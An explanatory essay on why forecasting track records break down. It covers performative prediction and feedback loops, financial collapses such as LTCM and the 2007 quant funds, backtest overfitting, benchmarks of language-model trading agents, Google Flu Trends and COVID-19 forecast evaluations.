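Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Standard theory scores a model *θ* on cases from a fixed distribution, whereas in performative prediction the distribution, *D*(*θ*), depends on which model is in use. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

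PR(*θ*) = E[loss(*z*; *θ*)], with cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

Since *θ* appears twice, a model can achieve low risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning, which means predicting current conditions well, and steering, which means pushing the world towards conditions that are easier to predict.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using the first. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower risk when each is scored on the data its own use would produce. In the city example, the forecast of 667 is both, because its error is zero.

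Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when outcomes are uncertain. In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-toss example, suppose the chance of a bank run is 70% if a trusted forecaster says 50%, and rises by two percentage points for every ten added to the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the chance is then exactly 75%, and its expected Brier score is 0.1875. A forecast of 83% raises the chance to only about 77%, but its expected score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.183. That forecast is optimal even though it exaggerates, because it makes the outcome more certain. The forecaster who exaggerates would therefore be expected to have the better track record, despite causing more bank runs.

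Stable forecasts have a different weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare them to echo chambers, because the data they generate never contradicts them. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasts can match observed frequencies perfectly and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In an extreme case, suppose each bank fails with the probability that the forecaster announces. If the forecaster says 50% for every bank, about half of them will fail and the forecasts will look well calibrated. If the forecaster had said 0% instead, no bank would have failed and the forecasts would have earned a perfect score.

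A more realistic example comes from medicine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model estimates at 9%. The hospital reserves its blood-oxygenating machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get one and dies. Developers then retrain the model on data that includes this death, and its estimates for similar patients fall further. Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, this may indicate that its use helped them.

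### When retraining settles down

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. Suppose the city's health department first forecasts 1,000 cases, then always forecasts the previous week's number, while the underlying threat stays the same. Its forecasts will be 1,000, 500, 750, 625, 688 and so on. Their distance from the stable forecast of 667 halves each week, so retraining converges to it.

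Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the sensitivity, which measures how far the data can move for a given change in the model, *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss, and *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data changes. For squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1. In the city it is 0.5, because each extra forecast case prevents half a case. If the response were twice as strong, the forecasts would alternate between 1,000 and 0 for ever, although a forecast of 500 would come true. With the school closures, the forecasts also alternate under retraining, and there is no stable forecast.

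*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls it "patently false in practice" to assume that responses to predictions are smooth and limited in strength. Doctors, for example, often treat patients whose risk exceeds a threshold, so a tiny change in a prediction can greatly change the outcome. The paper shows that choosing at random from a suitable mixture of models is stable however people respond, and that developers can find such a mixture with relatively few deployments. But stability doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In the school example, a forecaster could alternate at random between probabilities just above and just below 50%. Outbreaks would then occur half the time, and no fixed forecast would score better on the resulting data, but the Brier score would be about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%.

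### When the response itself changes

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model always produces the same distribution of cases. People's responses may not be so constant. Suppose the city's residents grow tired of warnings, so that a forecast now cuts cases by only 0.0001*F*. The outcome becomes 1,000 − 0.1*F*:

| Published forecast | Cases with the original response | Cases with the weaker response |
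|---|---|---|
| 667 | 667 | 933 |
| 909 | 545 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 900 |

Under the weaker response, the once-perfect forecast of 667 is followed by 40% more cases than it predicted, even though the virus is no more infectious than before. A forecast now has to be about 909 to come true. The ranking of forecasters has also changed. Under the original response, a naive forecaster who always said 1,000 missed by 500 cases, while the one who said 667 was exactly right. Now the naive forecaster misses by 100 and the other by 267, so choosing by past accuracy would pick the less accurate one.

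Responses to lockdowns weakened in a similar way during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, which covers 93 countries, median travel to workplaces was 36% below normal at the start of a lockdown and fell considerably further over the next two weeks. It then rose slowly, and after 52 days it was back to 35% below normal. These were responses to orders, though, and responses to forecasts may fade at a different rate.

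Forecasters can try to model how people respond. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (2026) compares models of the first COVID-19 wave in 20 US locations. In at least 18 locations, models in which people became more careful as deaths rose fitted better than a model with constant transmission. But a good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model describes that response correctly. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) notes that different models can fit the same data about equally well while implying different epidemics. It also cites a review of COVID-19 models with changing behaviour, in which only 25% of the studies compared forecasts with what happened.

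### A warning that helped to defeat itself

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) modelled the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The model projected about 23,000 reported cases in Liberia by 31 October if nothing changed, but the actual count was 6,525. Frieden and Damon (2015) write in *Ebola in West Africa* that the model's worst-case scenarios helped to stimulate a massive international response. The model had also projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by the following January if urgent action were taken, and Frieden and Damon put the actual number at 8,500 to 24,000. The model therefore looks very wrong or quite accurate depending on which projection one scores.

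The warning can't have caused the whole difference. Frieden and Damon worked for the CDC, so they were assessing their own agency's model. Washington and Meltzer (2015), also from the CDC, later estimated in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* that isolating and treating patients from 23 September onwards had prevented 9,097 cases by the end of October. Adding these to the 6,218 cases in their fitted model gives about 15,300, still far below 23,000. Earlier changes in behaviour may explain the rest, or the original projection may have been too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* investigates whether the epidemic also slowed partly because some people were much more exposed to the virus than others.

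The CDC's two projections were conditional forecasts, which state what will happen under each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that these can be correct even where no ordinary forecast is. In the school example, "an outbreak if schools stay open, none if they close" is true whatever officials decide. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) uses the same distinction to defend Imperial College London's COVID-19 model of March 2020, which led the UK to change its strategy drastically. Critics called the model's projections too pessimistic, but the worst ones described what would happen without the measures the government then took.

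This defence also makes a track record harder to build. Officials either close the schools or leave them open, so evaluators can directly score only the half of each conditional forecast that covers the choice officials made. Officials often most need to know what would have happened under the other choice.

### When success undoes itself

An AI forecaster often earns its record before many people act on its forecasts, for example in backtests or tournaments. Grunberg and Modigliani called a prediction private if it can't affect events. In the city, a private forecast of 1,000 cases would be exactly right every week. If the health department began publishing these forecasts after years of such accuracy, the first published one would be double the true number. The earlier record would be genuine, but it would only show how accurate the forecasts were when nobody in the city had heard them.

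This gets worse when many people use the same system, because they all respond in the same way. Drivers who all follow the same app take the road it recommends, whereas if they relied on different sources, their mistakes would partly cancel out and traffic would spread across several roads. Similarly, traders who act on the same signal compete away the profit that made it attractive.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, argues that odds showing a candidate far ahead may help that candidate by attracting donors, or hurt them by making the result seem so certain that supporters stay home. It finds the strongest evidence of self-fulfilling forecasts in finance. In elections, researchers struggle to separate the effect of the odds from that of polls, debates and news coverage.

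Popular forecasters don't always fail. If a system was already widely used while it built its record, the record reflects how people respond to its forecasts, and it remains a fair guide as long as those responses stay the same. If use spreads slowly and people respond weakly, retraining can keep up with the resulting changes.

A forecast can't change an outcome that people can't affect. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* contrasts epidemics with the weather, which human responses to forecasts do not measurably change. A hurricane will follow the same path even if millions of people read the forecast, but the number of deaths depends on how many of them leave the coast. If everyone there used the same system, its forecasts of the storm's path could therefore stay accurate while its forecasts of the death toll became far too high.

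## What happened to successful records in finance?

Investors score forecasts precisely and invest money based on them, so finance has unusually long-running evidence of how successful records end. Two of the best-known collapses were of funds that relied on mathematical models, years before language models existed.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994, and its team included two Nobel laureates. The fund looked for similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close, so it expected to profit whether markets rose or fell. Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* gives its returns as 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in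 1996 and 17% in 1997. At those rates, $1 invested at the start would have grown to about $2.83 after four years.

The gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to magnify its gains, a practice called leverage. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors without shrinking its positions, so each remaining dollar of capital supported more risk. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) that the fund had $4.8 billion of capital in January 1998 and held more than $125 billion of assets that August, a ratio of over 25 to 1.

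On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended debt payments. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets that they could easily sell, and the gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened almost everywhere at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, or 44% of its capital. It had $2.3 billion left, which a further fall of less than 2% in the value of its assets would have wiped out. On 23 September, 14 banks and brokerage firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. At that price the old owners' 10% was worth about $0.4 billion, a twelfth of what they had held in January.

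LTCM had said that its fund was about as risky as owning the S&P 500 without borrowing. Its risk models relied on data from more stable periods, and its losses were far larger than such models suggested were probable. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, likewise blames reliance on short-term history, along with concentration of risk. The fund reportedly held over 60,000 trades across many countries, but most of them amounted to the same bet that gaps would narrow. Its record therefore contained far fewer independent results than trades.

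The record also helped to cause the disaster. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that investors and lenders accepted very little information about the fund's risks, partly because of its "impressive track record". This weakened the outside checks that might have limited the fund's borrowing.

It is unclear whether LTCM's near-collapse counts as a regime change. Its record covered four mostly calm years, which could not show how often investors flee to safety, so the record had at least a peso problem. The firms that rescued the fund had recovered their money by the end of 1999, which suggests that the price gaps it bet on had not widened permanently. LTCM may have correctly expected that such gaps tend to close but underestimated how far they could widen first.

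### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% within days. These funds used computer models to buy hundreds of shares and sell others short, which means betting that their prices will fall. They held the two sides in equal amounts so that market-wide movements would cancel out. The main US share index rose on 7 and 8 August, the first two days of heavy losses.

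Khandani and Lo could not see quantitative hedge funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a similar but simple strategy. Each day it bought the previous day's losing shares and sold short the previous day's winners. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. They attribute the decline largely to growing competition, better technology and calmer markets.

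A fund could hide this decline by borrowing. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, it would have had to raise its leverage from 2:1 to almost 9:1. Investors who looked only at its returns would have seen a steady record, even though its return before leverage had shrunk by more than three-quarters and the fund had become much more fragile.

At 8:1 leverage, the simulated strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, a total of more than a quarter of its capital. On Friday it gained 23.7%. A fund that kept its positions all week would have lost only 1.7%, based on the sum of daily returns, but many funds had already cut theirs and missed part of the rebound.

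Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its shares quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its trades pushed down the prices of the shares it owned and pushed up those it had sold short. Other funds had built similar portfolios from the same historical data, so they lost money too. When they reduced their positions, they moved prices further in the same direction. Khandani and Lo stress that this account is tentative and rests on indirect evidence, but the sharp rebound fits a temporary rush to sell better than a permanent failure of the strategies. Their follow-up study, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), also points to a temporary cause, because the high-frequency strategy they simulated lost heavily that week but made money before and after it.

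The comparison with 1998 is more troubling for anyone who relies on backtests. When Khandani and Lo ran their original strategy through August and September 1998, the LTCM crisis had no visible effect on it. A careful evaluator in 2006 could have concluded that the strategy had survived a crisis. But the growing popularity of such strategies had changed the market by 2007. Far more money was following them, often with more leverage, so a forced sale by one fund could now hurt all the others.

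### What happens to a pattern after publication

The best-known evidence on how much a typical record weakens comes from McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 characteristics that academic studies had linked to later share returns, such as a company's size or the recent rise in its share price. For each characteristic, they simulated a portfolio that bought the 20% of shares with the highest expected returns and sold short the 20% with the lowest.

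They compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years covered by the original study's data (27 on average), the time between the end of those data and publication (almost five years), and the time since publication (13 years). This design separates two reasons why a pattern might fade. If researchers found the pattern by luck because they searched through so many, which is called data mining, its returns should fall as soon as the original data end. If the pattern is real but traders learn of it from the publication and compete its profits away, its returns should fall only after publication.

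| Explanation | Returns between the original data and publication | Returns after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pure data mining | fall to zero | stay at zero |
| Real pattern, fully traded away once published | unchanged | fall to zero |
| Real pattern, no response from traders | unchanged | unchanged |
| What McLean and Pontiff found | 26% lower | 58% lower |

The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data, or about 7% a year, and about 3% a year after publication. Returns fell 26% before publication, but some of that drop probably came from traders who had read early drafts. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that data mining can explain. That leaves at least 32 percentage points, over half of the total decline, as the effect of publication.

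Other evidence also suggests that traders reduced these returns by acting on the published patterns. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more often, and short sellers increasingly targeted the shares expected to do poorly under each pattern. Returns fell less where the shares were costly or risky to trade. Each portfolio also began to move more closely with portfolios built on other published patterns, the kind of overlap that hurt funds in August 2007.

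McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell by 53% after publication even when they compared each portfolio with the average of all the portfolios in the same month. This comparison removes any trend the portfolios share, such as a decline caused by trading becoming cheaper and more competitive.

The two headline numbers make the split between luck and traders' response look more certain than it is. Any part of the return that was due to luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, but the average return did not fall at all in the first 12 months afterwards. Part of the 26% may therefore also be a response by traders, although estimates for single years are noisy.

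However, McLean and Pontiff could reject the hypothesis that returns fell to zero after publication. On average, about 40% of the original return survived. A record of this type is therefore still useful, but anyone relying on it should expect much weaker results than it shows.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* looks for features that predict how much of its Sharpe ratio (return per unit of volatility) a published pattern will lose. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation, and the loss is five percentage points larger for each later year. This could be because traders now respond more strongly to published patterns, or because researchers now search through more patterns before they find one worth publishing. The other important predictors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, relate directly to fitting past data too closely. So luck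 still seems to explain a substantial part of the loss.

### How many strategies did someone try?

Data mining has a close relative in the testing of trading systems, called backtest overfitting. A developer tries many versions of a strategy on the same past data and reports the best one. The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Over *T* years, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√*T*. The best of *N* such strategies will therefore have an average Sharpe ratio of about

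*m*(*N*) / √*T*,

where *m*(*N*) is the average highest value in *N* independent draws from a standard bell curve.

| Unskilled strategies tried | Average best Sharpe ratio over six months | Average best over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.7 |

Most investors would be delighted with a true Sharpe ratio of 2. A developer who tests ten worthless strategies over six months can expect the best one to have a measured ratio above 2. Over 20 years, even the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would have an unremarkable ratio. These comparisons assume independent strategies, whereas real variants of a strategy resemble one another and so count as fewer independent tries.

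Tests of language models as traders have mostly been short. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies chosen to cover the main designs. Of the ten that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a full year. None of the studies corrected statistically for the number of versions tried. For example, FinMem's developers chose the system's risk setting by checking which one earned the most in the test period itself. They also ran the system five times and reported a significance test, but neither step corrects for that choice.

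Future information can also enter a test through the choice of shares. Another system, FinCon, was tested only on companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test, because it depends on the number of articles published later.

### Language-model traders over two decades

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested such systems over a much longer period. They built a framework called FINSABER to test FinMem and a similar system, FinAgent, both of which decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share.

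Li and colleagues first tested trading systems built on language models on four well-known companies from October 2022 to April 2023, a setting in which such systems had appeared to do well. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares, which fell by 20% over those six months. They had also reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.7, which is about what the best of 20 unskilled strategies would achieve over six months. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem over the same dates, it gained 20% with one language model and 5% with another. Both results still beat holding Tesla, but a change in the market can't explain why they were smaller than the reported gain, because both tests covered the same period.

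They then extended the test to 2004–2024. To avoid picking companies already known to have succeeded, they drew shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the market. In one version, they chose five shares at random for each window, 91 companies in all. Buying and holding these shares earned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem.

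Li and colleagues also estimated each system's alpha, the return left after subtracting what its general market exposure would have earned. None of the estimates was statistically significant. The most favorable result was FinAgent's on shares with strong recent gains, where it earned 14% a year, compared with 9.9% for holding the shares. Its estimated alpha was 6.6%, but its results varied so much that luck could easily explain that figure.

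These results mainly show luck and selective testing. Most of the 20 years came before FinMem's successful original six-month test, so a later change in the market can't explain the poor results. The weaker results on the original dates also count against the idea that the systems suit only recent markets. The language models, which included GPT-4o, may also have been trained on text about much of the period, which should have improved their results.

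Li and colleagues compared market regimes by sorting calendar years according to the S&P 500's return. In bull years, when the index rose by at least 20%, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, against 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In bear years, when the index fell by at least 20%, buying and holding averaged −0.28, FinAgent −0.38 and FinMem −0.97. Both systems took too little risk in rising markets and too much in falling ones.

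However, the evidence for the bear-market result is weak. The index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022, so 2008 seems to be the only bear year in the sample, even though the test covers thousands of trading days and dozens of companies.

### Three markets and 91 runs

A newer benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers more recent models and checks more carefully for leaks. Wang built it for *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, published in November 2026. It replays three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to November 2026. Every fifth trading day, a language model receives prices, indicators and news for 56 large companies and chooses what to buy and sell. Its orders go through at the next day's opening prices, with trading costs. Wang tested six models from four vendors in 91 runs. The models ranged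 from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones and did not include the strongest models of 2026.

The table gives average returns from runs in which the models were not shown company names or dates. Trend following is a simple rule based on average past prices.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 to 11 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | +7.8% |
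| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | +6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run each) | +25.4% | +0.4% | +8.1% |
| Trend following | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna beat the market by 15 percentage points in 2022 because it kept most of its money out of shares, so that result alone doesn't show that it was a gifted investor. Its portfolio moved only about 0.29% for each 1% move in the market, so when the market fell 18.6%, the portfolio should have lost roughly 5%, before interest on its cash. Holding so little in shares left it 16 points behind the market in 2020.

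To separate skill from broad market effects, Wang compared each run's daily returns with four influences: the whole market, company size, growth shares and shares with recent gains. Exposure to these accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, the return left over after accounting for these influences.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because one year of trading is a short test. The typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been statistically significant. The average alpha over all the runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. If models of this kind have a positive average alpha, it is probably tiny.

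The individual decisions support the same conclusion. Wang replaced the share in each decision with a random share from the same sector on the same day. The models' runs ranked at the 54th percentile among these random versions on average, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill. The models also timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

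Chance alone could change the models' ranking. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run isn't enough to rank most of them.

The benchmark also measures how much look-ahead can add to apparent returns. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for a day after good company news and sells it short after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date alone, so a headline published at 16:05 is paired with that day's 16:00 closing price. Tested this way on 2026 data, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade. When it could trade only from the next opening after publication, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The market and the rule were the same in both tests, so the whole apparent profit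 came from trading on news before it was published.

A model's memory can have a similar effect. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its answers and the real movements was 0.69, where 1 means the rankings matched perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

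Memory is by far the best explanation for the high correlation in 2022, because the model had no data from which to forecast. The later fall alone would not justify that conclusion, since a forecaster can also become less accurate in a new regime. As Xu and colleagues point out, a test on later dates also changes the market conditions, so a decline does not prove that memory was responsible. Memory did not produce a significant alpha in the trading runs, even in years that the training data of all six models might have covered. It could still inflate other backtests, especially those that give the model real names and dates.

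The clearest sign that the market itself changed is that the returns from the same exposures changed. The models gained from favouring growth shares in 2020 but avoided losses by staying away from them in 2022. A model can therefore lose a good record without getting worse at choosing shares, if the style that earned the record stops being profitable.

### Live trading

Live trading rules out both kinds of look-ahead. Wang lists several public arenas in which language models trade on current prices and news, and notes that thousands of agents already trade with their users' money. But live records take time to build, and one of these arenas, LiveTradeBench, ran for only 50 days. If alpha is as noisy there as in Wang's runs, its standard error over 50 days is about 16% a year, so only an alpha of about 32% a year, or two standard errors, could be distinguished from chance.

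A more realistic edge would take much longer to confirm. For a true alpha of 3% a year to reach twice its standard error, the record must last

(2 × 7.2 / 3)² ≈ 23 years.

Few AI models stay in use for even two years, and the market is unlikely to stay the same for 23 years. Making many bets can shorten the wait only if their results are independent.

The 2026 part of rta-bench-1 is close to a live test for the three models whose training data ended before 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 6.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 7.2% and the small Llama 3.2 lost 0.6%, while the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%. These results give no evidence that the models could beat the market. They also don't show that the models chose bad shares, because all three held much of their money in cash while the market rose.

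The most striking evidence on the other side comes from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of future events. One trader there used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, doubling the stake about every two weeks on average.

Skill seems a more likely explanation for this result than luck. A bettor with no skill who starts with $35 and bets at fair odds has at most a 35 in 1,940,000 chance of ever reaching $1.94 million, or about 1 in 55,000, and fees make the chance smaller. Luck is therefore plausible only if tens of thousands of people were betting this aggressively and the rest went unnoticed. Knowing the number of independent bets would help settle the question, because a profit from thousands of small trades is much harder to achieve by luck than one from a few very large trades. The benchmarks do not rule out skill here, because they tested models on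 the shares of large companies, which many professionals study closely. Prices on a young exchange may contain more obvious mistakes.

The same trader has said that the easy money on Kalshi is gone. This would happen if other people noticed the same mistakes, perhaps with the same AI tools, and traded until the prices were right. McLean and Pontiff saw profits shrink over years as traders learned from academic journals, but on Kalshi the change may have taken only months.

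Returns also tend to fall as bets get larger. Someone can often place a $35 bet without moving the price, but a million-dollar bet needs other people to take the opposite side, and they will usually demand a worse price for the bettor. So even if the whole $1.94 million came from skill, someone using the same method with that much money now should expect a far lower rate of return.

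## What happened to forecasting models during epidemics?

Epidemic forecasters have to cope with new viruses, changes in people's behaviour and changes in how the data are produced, although traders can't compete away their edge as they can in finance. One widely admired model failed within months of its launch, even though its developers had tested it carefully.

### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how much influenza there was in the United States. The CDC already tracked this through a network of doctors, who reported what share of visits were for influenza-like illness, but its figures came out one to two weeks late. Google could estimate the same share within about a day.

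To build the model described in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tested 50 million of the most common search queries separately to see how closely each one's weekly frequency matched the CDC's figures in nine regions between 2003 and 2007. Adding up the 45 best queries gave the most accurate estimates. All 45 had some connection with influenza, but the top 100 also included searches about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

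The researchers then tested the model on 42 weeks of data from 2007–08 that they had not used to build it. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. They warned that they could not be sure how people would search in a pandemic, and that searches by worried but healthy people might push the estimates too high.

Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from Google searches, greatly underestimated illness in the spring of 2009, when a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, began in the United States. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the correlation between the model's estimates and official surveillance data fell from 0.91 before the pandemic to 0.29 during the pandemic's first wave. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data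 for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, calculated that the model detected only about 3% of that wave's excess illness nationally.

Part of the explanation is that people searched less than expected for complications of influenza, such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Searches about complications and their symptoms had made up 48% of the model's search volume. Searches for "symptoms of flu", though, still tracked the illness closely. Cook and colleagues add that the virus spread in spring and summer, when sick people may use different search terms. This was concept shift, because the same amount of illness now came with fewer of the searches the model counted.

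The test on 2007–08 data could not have revealed this weakness, because it covered another ordinary winter. Any search that becomes common in winter will seem to track influenza as long as influenza also arrives in winter. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes the original model as "part flu detector, part winter detector". It points out that Google had searched through 50 million queries to match only 1,152 data points, so many queries were likely to fit by coincidence. Testing on new data normally exposes coincidental matches, but it does not expose those that recur every year.

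Google replaced the model in September 2009 with a version that used about 160 queries and was also trained on data from the first wave. The new version followed the rise and fall of the autumn wave closely. But at the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that influenza-like illness accounted for 10.6% of doctor visits, when the CDC's figure was 6.1%. Olson and colleagues found that it overestimated the excess illness over the whole season by a factor of 2.7.

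Yet its correlation with the CDC's weekly figures that season was still about 0.95. Correlation measures only how closely two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always double the truth would have a correlation of 1. *Social media*, a paper on outbreak surveillance, repeats a description of the original model as 97% accurate, which is a much stronger claim than a correlation of 0.97.

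Lazer and colleagues found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Alarming news coverage, which many people blamed, can't easily explain an error that lasted two years. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine contributed. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it had begun listing possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". Someone with a cough might then search for influenza treatments because Google had suggested it.

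Searches for influenza treatments, and for how to tell influenza from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the model's 45 queries. If the explanation is right, Google's engineers changed the link between illness and searches while improving a different product.

Google Flu Trends was also less accurate than a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures. Its average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for the projection. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015, but researchers still use search data as one input among several. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025), for example, tests it in forecasts of influenza hospitalizations one week ahead.

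### Forecasts of COVID-19 cases

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much broader test than Google Flu Trends, which was a single model, because dozens of teams forecast the same numbers at the same time. In April 2020 the CDC and researchers at the University of Massachusetts set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, where teams submitted weekly forecasts in a common format before anyone knew the outcomes. The Hub combined these into a single forecast, called an ensemble. It also published a baseline forecast that next week's number would equal last week's, with a range based on past weekly changes.

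*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made up to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level, and 11 beat it at national level. The paper's abstract says that most forecasts beat the baseline, but its state-level results do not support this. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) used a different measure of error and also found that about two-thirds of case models did worse than a forecast of no change. No type of model was best in every wave.

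The forecasters were also overconfident. During the growth phases of the winter 2020–21, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within their 95% ranges. The baseline model predicted no change, so its central forecast was wrong in every surge, but it beat most teams in these periods because its ranges were wider.

The scoring rule explains how this can happen. For a 95% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose a confident team forecasts 900 to 1,100 cases. Its penalty is 200 if the outcome is 1,000, but if the outcome is 1,200 the penalty becomes

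200 + 40 × 100 = 4,200.

A cautious range of 600 to 1,400 has a penalty of 800, its width, whenever the outcome falls inside it. The weighted interval score averages such penalties over several ranges. A forecaster with narrow ranges can therefore score well for months and then lose the whole advantage in one surge.

The CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021 because they had repeatedly been unreliable when cases were changing fastest. In the last set it posted, the reported numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95% range in most places, even one week ahead. Averaged over the whole period, however, the ensemble did at least as well as the baseline in every state.

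New variants caused some of the models' errors. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covers forecasts from early 2021, when restrictions in both countries were fairly stable. The models still had trouble with the rebound in cases in March, as the Alpha variant took over. Only four of the 15 models explicitly represented more than one variant, and only in some weeks.

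A model's record can leave out the periods that were hardest to forecast. In the US evaluation, LNQ-ens1 was by most measures better than every other model at forecasting cases, and its 95% prediction intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows how accurate it would have been during Delta or Omicron.

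### Why deaths were easier to forecast

Many of the same teams did much better at forecasting deaths. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 models with the baseline between April 2020 and October 2021. Eighteen had lower errors than the baseline. The ensemble's error was 39% lower, and its 95% ranges contained 90% of outcomes.

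That evaluation ended before Omicron, which makes the comparison with cases somewhat unfair. European data allow a fairer comparison because they cover cases and deaths over the same 12 months, to March 2022. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that the ensemble's performance declined at longer horizons for cases but stayed stable up to four weeks ahead for deaths.

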